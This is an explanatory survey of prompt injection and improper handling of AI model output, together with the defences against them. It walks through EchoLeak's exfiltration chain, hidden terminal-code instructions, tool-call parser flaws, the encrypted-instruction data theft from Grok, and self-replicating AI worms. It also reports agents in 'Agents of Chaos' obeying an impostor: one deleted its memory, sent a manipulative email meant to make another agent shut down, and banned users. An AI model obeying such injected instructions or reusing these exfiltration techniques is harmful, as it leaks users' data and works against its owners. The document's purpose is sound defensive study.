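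EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's emails and files. The security firm Aim Security found it in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. An outsider emails an employee, who later asks Copilot a question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents and follows the instructions in the email. It writes an image address containing the most sensitive details it retrieved, and the employee sees what looks like a broken image.

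Microsoft had three defences against this, and the attack got past all of them:

- A classifier checked incoming text for injections, but the email read like an ordinary request to its human recipient.
- A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a variant of Markdown that puts the address at the end of the text, like a footnote.
- A browser rule allowed images only from approved domains, but one approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch any address on request, including the attacker's.

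Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Security published it, and reported no sign that anyone had used it against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

Researchers had demonstrated leaks similar to EchoLeak before, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling it the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data theft in a production system. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, Copilot, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. That attack also used an email to make Copilot collect data from the inbox, but the user had to click a link to send it. *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, a researcher's post on the blog Embrace The Red, shows that Grok's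 iPhone app displayed images from outside servers and could leak data without a click. EchoLeak is more notable for defeating several defences in a row.

### Displays that run scripts

Web pages are written in HTML, which can contain scripts as well as text. The browser runs a script with whatever access the visitor has on that site. A chat page should therefore escape the model's answers, so that any HTML in them appears as text.

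The security firm Quarkslab found a customer's chat page that didn't do this. The firm's testers attacked the live system at the customer's request, then published a reconstruction built around a fictional medical assistant. They asked the chatbot to include HTML with a script in its answer. It did, and the browser ran the script, although at this point it affected only the testers' own conversation.

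Two ordinary web flaws made the attack much more serious. The script could read the cookie that identified a logged-in user. The site also gave each conversation a predictable address and never checked whether the person opening a conversation owned it. An attacker could send an administrator the address of a prepared conversation. When the administrator opened it, the script would send their cookie to the attacker, who could use it to take over the whole platform.

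In this attack, unlike EchoLeak, the user was the attacker and the model only repeated what they typed. The harm fell on the next person to open the conversation. Quarkslab's reconstruction is good evidence that a site can turn harmless copying into an account takeover by displaying answers without escaping them. It isn't evidence of how readily models comply, because Quarkslab used a customised model after the original became unavailable.

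### Terminals

Programming agents often run in a terminal, which displays text but also acts on escape sequences. These are short codes in the text that change its colour, move the cursor or clear the screen. MITRE, which maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that escape sequences can also create fake prompts and, in some terminals, run code.

Models can write terminal control codes. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* demonstrated this in 2024 with a small program that summarised files and web pages using OpenAI's GPT-4o. A hostile page made the model write codes that changed the colours, moved the cursor and cleared the screen. Other codes put text on the user's clipboard, and some terminals kept the line break at the end, which can make a pasted command run immediately. Apple's terminal could also leak data without a click, because a code could make it look up a domain name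 that contained private text. The author wrote the program for these tests, so the results show what terminals allow but not how many products were at risk.

Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) describes a similar weakness in Claude Code version 0.2.76, which didn't filter escape sequences out of text from external tools. A malicious tool could return an instruction in white letters on a white background, which the model could read but the user couldn't see. In the demonstration, Claude then advised the user to download software from the attacker's server. A tool could also print an instruction, move the cursor back, and print a reassuring scan report over it. These escape sequences came from tools, but a terminal handles them the same way when a model outputs them.

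Escape sequences can also alter approval requests. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-35651*, several versions of the AI agent OpenClaw from early 2026 let tool titles carry these sequences into approval prompts and permission logs, where they could change what the user saw. Details supplied by the harness are therefore reliable only if the harness also makes these sequences harmless. This is easy, because the sequences that modern terminals recognise all begin with the same character. Trail of Bits recommends replacing that character, and Embrace The Red prints it in a visible form.

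### Tool-call parsers

A tool parser searches the model's output for calls and passes them to the harness. A call is only text in a certain format, as Bölük (2026) stresses in *The Minutiae of Tool-calling*, so the parser has to separate real calls from text that merely looks like one.

The vLLM parser for the Hermes format finds tool calls by searching for an opening tag. If there is none, it treats the whole output as an ordinary answer. Otherwise, it extracts the text between the opening and closing tags, or everything after the opening tag if the closing tag is missing. A programmer might ask how the format works, and the model might answer with a complete example that deletes a file. The parser could extract the example as a real call, and the harness would run it if it had a tool of that name.

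Some models use a control token as the opening tag, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because the parser searches the output after software has converted the tokens to text. By then, the control token looks identical to the same tag spelled out in ordinary tokens.

The risk grows when one program accepts several formats, because more kinds of quoted text can then cause an action. adk_model's *tool_call_parser.rs*, part of a programming library, recognises the text tags of several model families and converts them into real calls, so that agents work even on servers that don't handle tool calls. Neither program's code shows how often a quotation becomes a call in practice.

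Cases of parsers that run data as code are better documented. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* describes vLLM's parser for Qwen3-Coder, a programming model. The parser converted complex values in tool calls with Python's "eval" function, which runs text as a program. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and says that an attacker with an account could run any code on the server by getting the model to put it in a tool call. Even if the call was well-formed and the tool harmless, the server would have run the attacker's code before the harness received the call. vLLM's developers have fixed the flaw.

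### Two parsers, one call

In many agents, a guard (a program or person) approves each tool call before a separate program, the executor, runs it. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, show that the guard and the executor can extract different calls from the same text. JSON doesn't specify how to handle a repeated field, so one parser may keep the first value and another the last. Some parsers also ignore capitalization in field names.

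In one example, a user asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. An attacker who controls a program between the model and the agent rewrites the call to include both the user's reservation and another customer's, under field names that differ only in capitalisation. The guard finds the user's reservation and approves the call, but the executor cancels the other customer's. The log records only the approved cancellation of the user's reservation.

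An attacker who can only plant text for the model to read has a harder task. The ten models that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested never wrote a repeated or disguised field name among a call's own fields. But some arguments contain JSON text of their own, such as the contents of a file, and the models copied such names into these word for word. The models copied them as data, but a later parser treated them as structure. When the researchers replayed 84 of these calls, a guard written in Python and an executor written in Go disagreed about 82 of them.

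A malicious tool provider has an easier method. The researchers copied the public description of a legitimate tool and added one field, with a note explaining what to put in it. In 29 of 30 trials, the model entered the name of the user's workstation. The guard approved the call because it didn't see the extra field.

Tool calls can also change without an attacker. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) replayed 11,982 recorded calls that it classed as exposed to this problem, using several harnesses on Windows. In 1,199 of them, or 10.0%, the tool received a different action from the one the model had written. The rate was 67.0% for calls with a pair of backslashes and 100% for those of at least 8,000 characters. The harnesses reported every changed call as a success, and an audit of only the model's output would miss all of these changes. The 10% rate applies only to calls classed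 as exposed, and on Linux fewer steps could alter a command.

The harness must also check that the model is allowed to use the tool. *The unauthorized tool call problem* (2026) describes a demonstration with this check turned off, in which Claude Opus 4.6 called a restricted tool when the user told it to.

### Build systems

Software projects use build systems to test and publish their code automatically. On GitHub, a project can set up a workflow, a series of commands that runs when someone proposes a change or reports a bug. Some projects now include a model in the workflow to label bug reports or draft release notes.

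The model's output can become a command in two ways. A workflow may paste the answer into a shell script. If the answer contains punctuation that ends one command and starts another, the shell runs both, just as a database runs a command entered as part of a name. The workflow may also give the model a tool for running commands directly.

Daelman's *PromptPwnd* warned about both in December 2025 and demonstrated an attack on the workflow of Google's Gemini command-line tool. The workflow gave a Gemini model the text of each new bug report and let it edit reports by running certain commands. Daelman's firm, Aikido, tested the attack on a private copy of the project with test keys. It submitted a report that contained hidden instructions, and the model followed them, replacing the report's text with the project's secret access keys. In the public project, anyone could have read them. Google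 fixed the workflow within four days.

Google's workflow stored the text of the report in variables, which avoided the older mistake of letting the shell run that text as a command. But the model still received the text and then wrote a valid command using a tool it was allowed to use, so more careful quoting would not have helped.

Daelman also reports that at least five Fortune 500 companies had vulnerable workflows, but doesn't name them, and Aikido sells a product that searches for such flaws. Later findings make it more plausible that the problem is widespread. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) describes flaws in workflows that used Claude Code, Gemini and Codex. The consequences included stolen credentials and attackers running their own code. The makers of all three tools released fixes, and Google rated its flaw 10, the maximum severity.

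By default, the Claude Code and Codex workflows run only for people who can already change the project, but both have an option that removes this limit. Daelman found that an outsider who could trigger a Claude Code workflow could almost always obtain a privileged access key. Codex had a further safeguard, which the project would also have to turn off.

### Encrypted instructions in Grok and Gemini

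In August 2026, reports circulated that encrypted instructions could make Grok and Gemini act against their users. The reports stem from *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), which the security company Adversa AI published on 20 August. It describes one technique with two quite different results, and it demonstrates data theft only in Grok. Arntz (2026) also distinguishes the two results in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more*.

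The attack on Grok began when a user asked it to summarise a web page. The page contained encrypted text, the key, and a request to decrypt the text. A filter that only examines text can't decrypt an instruction, even with the key beside it, because decryption requires running a program. Grok could run programs, so it decrypted the text and received the attacker's instructions as the program's output.

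These instructions told Grok to build a second "decryption key" from the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and prompts from the conversation. Grok then put this text in a web address and opened it with its browsing tool, so the data left in the tool's request, not in Grok's visible answer. The user didn't have to click anything and received no warning.

This attack uses a different channel from the leak Embrace The Red had found in Grok's iPhone app, where displaying an image sent the data. Blocking images in the answer would have stopped that leak but not this one. The new attack is closer to ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a hidden instruction in an email made that agent search the user's inbox and visit a web address that contained the results. The request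 came from OpenAI's systems, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might not have noticed it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

A Gemini user typed a prompt to get a description of how to make an incendiary weapon. Gemini encrypted its answer before displaying it, so the safety filter had only unreadable text to check. This was a jailbreak by the user, and no private data leaked. A modified version also extracted Gemini's system prompt.

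Adversa AI reported the Grok attack to xAI on 3 June and could still reproduce it on 19 August. It withheld the working text and published no success rates, and it sells a product that it says blocks such attacks. The video and the record of Grok's actions support the claim that the theft worked at least once, but not Adversa AI's explanation that models trust the results of their own programs more than web pages. To test that explanation, Adversa AI would have had to give Grok the same instructions in plain text, with no filter blocking them, and compare how often Grok followed them in each case.

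### Old flaws with a new source

Many security engineers regard improper output handling as a set of familiar web flaws in which the dangerous text now comes from a model. OWASP's recommendations support this view, as they include escaping output for the receiving program, limiting what a browser may load, and using parameterised queries, all of which web developers did long before chatbots. Quarkslab also calls its findings mundane and mainly recommends validating and escaping every response from the model. This view is right for unescaped HTML, escape sequences and vLLM's use of "eval", because in each case a program treated data as code, and the fix would be the same if a person had typed the data.

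Testing is harder than it used to be. A form on a website normally handles the same text the same way each time, but a model may repeat a script in one run and leave it out in the next. If it repeats the script in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that 100 independent tests will all miss the problem. The variation also hinders attackers, but they can automate their attempts, as Quarkslab's testers did with a program that sent large numbers of prompts. The old remedies still work, because escaping works on every answer, however rarely the dangerous one appears. A developer therefore can't use good test results to justify leaving escaping out.

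Developers may also know the remedy but fail to apply it. Most have learned to distrust what a visitor types into a form, but the model's answer comes from a component they installed themselves. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre attributes the whole flaw to applications that trust model output too much. This is plausible, though it rests on the experience of people who find such flaws, not on a survey of developers. Attackers have long exploited a similar mistake in websites by submitting text that the site stores in its own database and later displays as if it were safe.

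The comparison is weakest when the output is valid and the program handles it correctly. Grok's browsing tool opened a well-formed address, as it was designed to. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks a chatbot to delete every table in a database, and the chatbot writes the query. Parameterised queries don't help here, because they protect the values inside a command that the developer wrote, and the model writes the whole command. The older principle of giving each component only the permissions it needs still helps. The shop can connect its chatbot to the database through an account that can't delete anything. The equivalent for Grok would be to restrict which addresses it may open, but a browsing assistant is much less useful if it can't visit unfamiliar websites.

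## When another model reads the output

Unlike a program, another model can follow an order in any wording, even after a summary or translation has changed it. If the model has tools, it can carry out the order within seconds, while a person might stop to question it. Models are therefore the readers most exposed to orders in ordinary language, whether an attacker planted them or a model invented them, as Claude Opus 5 did with its jailbreak-style script.

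The output can reach another model in a message between agents, in a memory or instruction file that a model writes for its own later use, or in a public post that other people's agents read.

### Why an agent may trust a colleague

An agent can treat most instructions on a web page as content, because web pages seldom have any authority over it. It can't do the same with messages from other agents, because in many systems one agent plans the work and tells the others what to do. A rule against following other agents' instructions would stop these systems from working.

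A message from another agent also hides where its content came from. Suppose a research agent reads a hostile page and reports that the next step is to run a certain command. The programming agent receives the command as a recommendation from another agent, much as Maya received the fraudster's account number in her own assistant's summary.

The harness can add to the problem by giving such messages the wrong role. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran the agent OpenClaw on a real server with test accounts for email and chat and a small cryptocurrency wallet. They tried 169 attacks on each of five models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 29.6%, but orders posted in a group chat by an unverified participant succeeded against every model. If all 15 group-chat attacks worked each time, only 3 of the other 154 attacks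 succeeded against the most resistant model.

Zhao and colleagues point out that some harnesses pass chat messages to the model under a role meant for instructions. A model that obeys such a message has read its label correctly, and the software that assigned the label is at fault. Chat is hard to compare with other channels because the orders in chat were open, while those in emails and documents were disguised in ten different ways. The chat sender was also a stranger, not another agent. To measure trust between agents, researchers would have to put the same order in a web page and in a message from a fellow agent.

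### Prompts that copy themselves

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built Morris-II, an email worm of the kind that Greshake and colleagues had foreseen. It targeted assistants that store incoming email and retrieve relevant messages when they draft a reply. The malicious email contained a jailbreak, an instruction to reproduce the whole text in the reply, and a harmful task such as adding private details from other emails. The recipient's assistant would then store the reply and could repeat the process when drafting its own replies.

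The researchers tested the worm in a closed system with 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant in one configuration. The worm could spread without anyone clicking anything, but only if the assistant stored, retrieved and processed the email automatically. The experiment showed that such a worm could work, but did not show that one was spreading through real email systems.

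Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, studied how an injected instruction spreads between agents that handle a task in sequence within a single application. One agent read a web page, PDF or email, and later ones planned, summarised, edited and wrote. A hidden instruction in the document told each agent to abandon its task, do something for the attacker and repeat the instruction to the next agent. A simpler version told only the first agent to pass on a command. When agents saw only part of the earlier conversation, the simpler version often failed to get past two agents, and only the self-replicating version could reach further.

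Both models in these tests, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, are now old. Attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o, although it was the more capable model. GPT-3.5 Turbo often garbled the instruction or did nothing, which stopped the attack from spreading. Lee and Tiwari also write that GPT-4o ignored 66% of self-replicating attacks and GPT-3.5 Turbo only 9%, but these seem to be shares of the attacks that failed. Once an injection has got through, a model that copies accurately is more likely to pass it on, so greater ability doesn't automatically slow the spread.

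In a second experiment, groups of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs, with one agent in each group infected at the start. Each agent kept memories of its conversations and retrieved three at a time, partly based on how important a model had rated them. The instruction reached all 10 agents in the smallest group after an average of 4.7 turns, and all 50 in the largest after about 11.

That result depended on an extra instruction in the injected text, which told the model that rated memories to give the text the highest score. Without this instruction, GPT-4o rated the text 1.94 out of 10, the agents soon stopped retrieving it, and the infection died out after three turns. An injection therefore has to stay in an agent's memory long enough to reach another agent, even in a group that readily obeys it. The setting also favoured the attacker, because the researchers let the injected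 text override the agents' original instructions.

Lee and Tiwari then tried putting the sending agent's name in front of each message, so that the next agent would not mistake it for a message from the user. On its own, this lowered the success rate by only 5%. It worked much better with other measures, and one combination stopped every attack they tried, though they wrote those attacks by hand and did not test automatically generated ones. The name is part of the text the model reads, unlike an origin label, which software keeps outside the model. Identifying the sender as another agent also doesn't determine whether the receiving agent should follow the message.

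### Later tests

Researchers have since repeated or extended these attacks. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reports that the email worm still worked when reproduced with Falcon3, an open-weight model released in December 2024. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of attacks that use prompts as malware, describes a demonstration called AgentHopper, in which an injection moved between programming agents through the code repositories they worked on. A repository suits a worm because it stores the text and delivers it to the next agent. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studies how worms spread across different agent platforms, again in a controlled environment.

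Some reports of worms demonstrate only part of the attack. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) shows that an email's subject line could make Google's Gemini assistant send information about the user's emails to an attacker. It also describes, but does not demonstrate, how the attack could spread from user to user by using the same method to collect the victim's contacts and email them the same instruction.

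*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 ways of injecting instructions into a system of six agents, designed to resemble a commercial one. Attacks succeeded 31.2% of the time, and four changes to the system's architecture reduced this to 4.2%. Because these rates cover the whole set of attacks, an individual route may have remained highly vulnerable, as group chats did in the tests of OpenClaw.

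### Agents among strangers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks in a live environment, where the agents dealt with people and with each other. Two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. The agents had email accounts, a shared Discord server, persistent memory and the ability to run commands. Each had an owner, and twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

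The agents did most of what non-owners asked unless it looked obviously harmful. One researcher invented an urgent deadline and obtained a list of 124 emails from an agent called Ash, then the text of nine emails unrelated to him. Another changed their display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash detected the deception in a channel where the two had already talked, because the account number hadn't changed. In a new private channel, it accepted the name and deleted its own memory files on the impostor's orders.

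A researcher tried to start a worm by asking an agent to publish a fake system update for other agents to read. The update contained encoded instructions telling those agents to send their identifiers to an outside address and spread a false alarm. The agent decoded the text, identified it as an attempt to steal data and refused to post it. It also refused when the same instructions appeared in an image.

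Contact between agents sometimes helped. A researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. Each then posted a summary of its day in a shared channel, which could also have carried an injection. Although nobody had told them to discuss the requests, Doug used the channel to warn Mira that they followed a pattern typical of social engineering, and Mira agreed to stop complying.

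Agreement between agents is weaker evidence than it looks. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his Discord account. Both correctly dismissed the email, but they checked the claim by asking the Discord account whether it was genuine, and a thief in control of the account would have given the same answer. Each agent also took the other's agreement as confirmation.

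Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to find out what could go wrong, not how often. Their cases show that capable models can fail in these ways under ordinary persuasion. The refusals are equally anecdotal, since several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded.

### Memory and instruction files

A model normally starts each session without any record of earlier ones, so many products let it save notes. OpenClaw puts several such files, including the agent's operating instructions, into the model's input on every turn, and the agent can edit all of them. A stranger's suggestion can therefore return in the next session as one of the agent's own rules. The injections that OpenAI found in its models' summaries worked the same way, but the models wrote them without a stranger's involvement.

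In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher who was not the owner of an agent named Ash persuaded it to write a "constitution" for the chat server with him. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the document was on an outside website where the researcher could still edit it. He added "holidays" on which agents should behave in particular ways. When he reminded Ash to check the date, it followed the new rules and sent another agent a manipulative email meant to make that agent shut down. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned.

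Ash then sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, without being asked. This relayed the attacker's instructions, whether or not Jarvis followed them, and the attacker could still change the linked document. A filter that checked the document when Ash first saved the link might have found only harmless rules.

Companies have used the same weakness for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that websites were adding "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request is to summarize the page, and also to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in links that people had received by email. All the companies were real businesses, including one that sold security products.

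The assistant has little reason to suspect such a request, because it arrives where the user's own words would and the role label doesn't show that a company wrote it. If the assistant saves the recommendation in its notes about the user, it will treat it as the user's preference in later sessions. A user who asks weeks later which supplier to choose may get the company's advertisement as advice. By then, the user has probably forgotten the button, and the assistant's memory may be the only remaining evidence.

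Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they worked. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its count of companies is probably too low, because the researchers looked only at links in email, and ready-made tools let any website add such a button. Users can check and delete what their assistant has saved, as Microsoft recommends, but few will look for an entry they don't know exists.

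### Public posts on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Agents read each other's posts and comments there, so a single post can reach many models with different owners and tools.

*The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,615,098 posts from Moltbook's first eleven weeks. The researchers searched the posts for 11 text patterns typical of injections, such as fake role labels, phrases that address any agent reading the post, and commands for sending requests to a web service. The search flagged 9,247 posts, or 0.35%, from 1,746 agents.

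This is a count of matching phrases, and Gautam and colleagues warn that they did not measure how many matches were real injections. An agent's post explaining how to use a web service would match, as would one quoting an attack to warn others. Most matches in Nakibly and Babo's similar search of GitHub were false alarms. Gautam and colleagues' search would also miss an injection in unusual wording. It covered only posts, not comments, and on the busiest day the archive captured fewer than a tenth of the posts.

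Counting all language that urges readers to act gives a much larger number. Manik and Wang, cited by Gautam and colleagues, found such language in 18.4% of Moltbook posts. Most control text is harmless, so this figure is weak evidence of how common attacks are. Manik and Wang also found that risky posts received more replies reminding others of the rules than neutral posts did, and these replies resemble Doug's warning to Mira.

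It isn't clear how much of this agents wrote on their own initiative. Gautam and colleagues describe the content as entirely machine-generated, but people choose what their agents do. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which tries to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour, cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Who wrote a hostile post makes no difference to an agent that reads it, but it matters to anyone who wants to use these posts as evidence that injections arise or spread among agents without human help.

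The archive also can't show whether the injections worked. It records who posted and who commented, but not which agents read a post or what they did afterwards on their owners' computers.

### When an injection spreads

Whether a self-replicating instruction spreads or dies out depends on how many new copies each message produces. If a message has n readers, each reader obeys with probability b, and one that obeys passes the instruction on with probability q, the average number of new infected messages is

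R = n × b × q

The number of copies tends to grow if R, the average number of new infected messages each one produces, is greater than 1, and to shrink if it is less. If each message has 40 readers, each with a 10% chance of obeying it, and those who obey have a 50% chance of passing it on, R is 2 and the fifth round of copies averages 32 messages. If only 2% of readers obey, R is 0.4 and the outbreak ends after an average of about 1.7 messages, including the first. R equals 1 in this example when 5% of readers obey, and hijack rates for current models fall on both sides of that threshold, depending on the model and the test.

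Under this formula, a defence that still lets some attacks through could stop a chain. In the six-agent system from *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, at most five other agents read each message. If every successful injection were passed on, a success rate of 31.2% would give R = 1.56, and 4.2% would give R = 0.21. These values are only illustrative, because the study's rates don't measure whether injections are passed on.

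However, the formula treats each infected agent as sending only one message. The email worm stays in the assistant's stored mail and can enter many replies. If about one in five of those replies compromises a new assistant, the worm spreads to more and more assistants once each infected one sends more than five replies. An agent that produces 0.4 new cases per message will produce 1.2 if it sends three messages before someone cleans its memory.

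It also leaves out models that relay an instruction without obeying it. If, as before, 2% of the 40 readers obey and half of those pass the instruction on, R is 0.4. If 5% of the others also quote the instruction in a summary or a warning that reaches another 40 agents, R rises to about 2.4, and most of the spread comes from models that would pass a hijack test.

Repeated exposure also raises the risk. A reader with a 2% chance of obeying each time has an 18% chance of obeying at least once in ten encounters, if the encounters are independent. But the spread eventually slows because fewer new readers are left to infect. This happened in Lee and Tiwari's simulated groups, as more conversations took place between agents that already carried the infection. People may also notice an outbreak and delete the messages.

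The most serious omission concerns groups of agents that run on the same model. An average of 2% could mean that every wording works on one reader in fifty, or that one wording in fifty works on every reader. In the second case, most attempts fail completely, but a wording that works has a b of 1, so each message yields 20 more, and the copies keep working because they are identical. An attacker who tries 50 wordings has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works. Real groups probably lie somewhere between these extremes, since an agent's instructions and history also affect what it does. For example, Doug and Mira both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, but only Mira moved the file.

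## Filters that follow fixed rules

A filter that follows fixed rules checks characters, formats, web addresses or recorded sources. It doesn't interpret wording, so an attacker can't hijack it with a phrase that would hijack a model. It always gives the same result for the same input, so an engineer can read the rule and work out what will pass. But it misses anything the rule doesn't cover, and it can damage legitimate text that happens to match.

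### Control tokens and tool calls

When the harness sends a model's answer back as part of the history, software splits the text into tokens again. A marker that the model wrote as ordinary text, perhaps while explaining a chat template, could then become a real control token and end a message early. To prevent this, the harness can split message content in a mode that produces only ordinary tokens, and add the control tokens itself.

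This deletes nothing, so the explanation of the template stays readable. But the model still receives the words and may act on them. Because of role confusion, a model can mistake a spelled-out user label for a real one, even if no parser would accept it.

A leaked control token is a real control token that the model generated in the wrong place and the software displayed. The harness should remove it by its number, before the output becomes text. Searching the finished text would also remove markers spelled out in ordinary characters, which would ruin an explanation of the template. Removing only the token leaves the text after it, which could be a command. A more cautious harness discards everything after a misplaced control token and runs the model again, which takes longer and sometimes loses good text.

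A strict parser accepts a tool call only if a real control token opens it, the tool exists, and the tool declares every field in the call. The control token requirement prevents the parser from accepting a call that is only quoted text, such as an example in a tutorial. The parser also rejects repeated fields, including those that differ only in capitalisation. If a guard approves the call, it should give the executor the parsed version. Otherwise, a second parser could read the same text differently and select another customer's reservation.

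Strict parsing makes calls with small mistakes fail, such as gpt-oss calls whose header fields are in the wrong order. The correction proposed for vLLM would repair those headers, but every repair rule also lets more kinds of text become actions. A strict parser also accepts any well-formed call, even one the model wrote because it followed instructions in a stranger's email.

### Encoding and permitted addresses

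OWASP recommends choosing how to encode, or escape, output based on where it will go, because different characters have special meanings in web pages and databases. Text that is harmless on a web page can still end one shell command and start another. Developers should therefore encode text at the last step, when they know its destination, and only once, because readers see codes instead of punctuation when text is encoded twice.

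Encoding everything would also disable intended headings and tables. Chat software can avoid this by converting a short list of Markdown features and encoding the rest. This leaves the words of the answer, including any instructions, unchanged.

Encoding is much less reliable when a model reads the data. Choi and colleagues planted inexact imitations of the punctuation that separates data fields. A JSON parser treats an escaped quotation mark as plain text, but a model may treat it as the end of a field. Across six models, these attacks succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time on JSON and 33.3% to 100% on web page data.

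An image link is valid Markdown, so encoding doesn't stop it from sending data. To prevent this, the software needs an allowlist of servers from which it may load images. To close the gaps that EchoLeak exploited, the software should check addresses after it converts the Markdown, when every kind of link has the same form. The list should also leave out servers that forward requests or let strangers store files.

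Allowlists are harder to apply to links than to images, because a search assistant has to cite sites that nobody listed in advance. But a link sends nothing until someone clicks it, whereas an image loads automatically. A product can block unlisted images and show unlisted links as plain text with the full address, though some users will still copy a bad address into their browser.

A content security policy makes the browser enforce the restriction too. The site sends the browser a list of permitted sources for scripts and images, and the browser refuses to load them from anywhere else, even if the chat software missed a link. The policy doesn't stop users from following links, and it has no effect on requests from outside the browser, such as the one Grok's browsing tool made in the attack on Grok.

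### Invisible characters and terminal codes

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character of the world's scripts, includes many invisible characters. Zero-width characters can split a word so that a search doesn't find it. Tag characters mirror the basic Latin alphabet, so an attacker can use them to write a whole sentence that a person can't see but a model may read.

A filter that deletes all invisible characters stops both tricks but damages ordinary text. Without its zero-width joiners, a family emoji splits into separate people. Persian spelling needs a zero-width non-joiner inside many words, and several Indian scripts use both characters to select letter shapes. The emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales each consist of a black flag followed by tag characters. A narrower rule permits these characters only where they have such a use, which leaves much less room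 for a hidden message.

Neither rule affects text hidden by its formatting, such as white letters on a white background. They also don't remove the Cyrillic letters that Torrielli and colleagues hid among Latin ones, because those letters are visible.

In a terminal, replacing the character that begins every escape sequence disables them all, including those for colour. A filter that permits only the colour codes would not stop the hidden instruction that Trail of Bits demonstrated, because white text on a white background needs no other codes. A harness can instead strip all the sequences from the output and add its own colours.

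### Output restricted to numbers and choices

None of these filters removes a sentence written in plain, visible letters. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues tested a design that does in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025). A quarantined model, which can't choose the agent's actions, reads the untrusted text and returns only numbers, true-or-false values or options from a list the developer wrote in advance. A second model, which has the tools, uses these values to decide what to do and never receives the text.

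The researchers built three agents in an ordinary and a protected version. The first figure in each pair is for the ordinary version.

| Agent | What the quarantined model returns | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each customer review | 31.7%, then 0% | 21.8%, then 22.4% |
| Scheduling meetings | A list of time slots | 63.0%, then 0% | 90.0%, then 91.0% |
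| Fixing bugs | The type of bug, with file and line numbers | 98.9%, then 0% | 68.3%, then 45.0% |

These zeros alone are weak evidence, because the researchers tested each agent with one fixed injection. A better reason to believe them is that the injected sentence never reaches the model that can use the tools.

The bug-fixing agent solved 81 of 180 problems instead of 123, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the loss of the written bug report. They had already tried to compensate by having a planning model study a clean copy of the code and write three possible repair plans. A judge that had seen the bug report then returned only the number of the best plan, so an attacker might influence which plan was chosen but couldn't add another.

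The design doesn't work for tasks in which the second model needs the original wording, such as answering the arguments in a letter. The developer must also know the possible answers in advance, and finding suitable fields for the bug reports took considerable testing.

A false value can still get through. A hostile review might persuade the quarantined model to give a product 10 out of 10. The shopping agent uses the median score, so one such review changes little, but someone who writes more than half of the reviews can set the result. Numbers can also encode text, and a 100-digit whole number can hold about 40 letters. The researchers limit the length of lists to prevent this, and a developer should limit the size of numbers for the same reason.

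Free text can also bypass the second model. In the scheduling agent, the quarantined model writes a description of the meeting and stores it in a variable that the second model can't read. The software then copies the description into the user's calendar. A sentence hidden there can't hijack the scheduling agent, but the user will read it, and so may another agent later.

### Constraints during generation

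A strict parser rejects a bad tool call after the model has written it. Software can also prevent the model from writing it, by changing the probabilities of the possible tokens. If A is the set of tokens that a policy permits at some position, the software replaces each probability p(v) with

p′(v) = p(v) / Σᵤ p(u) if v is in A, and 0 otherwise

where u runs over the tokens in A. The permitted tokens keep their relative chances and the others become impossible. The permitted set has to depend on neighbouring tokens, because most names take more than one. If only Alice and Bob may receive a message, and the tokens are "Al", "ice", "B" and "ob", a rule that checked each position separately would also allow "Alob".

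*Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to diffusion language models, which begin with a sequence of noise and revise it over many steps instead of writing from left to right. At each step, the paper's system, CoDA, finds the tool names and sensitive values in the current draft, excludes those the policy forbids, and lets the model adapt the rest. The policy comes from the user's request and then stays fixed. For example, if the user asks the agent to update an address using a letter, an instruction in the letter to redirect a payment has no effect, because the agent can't write a payment call.

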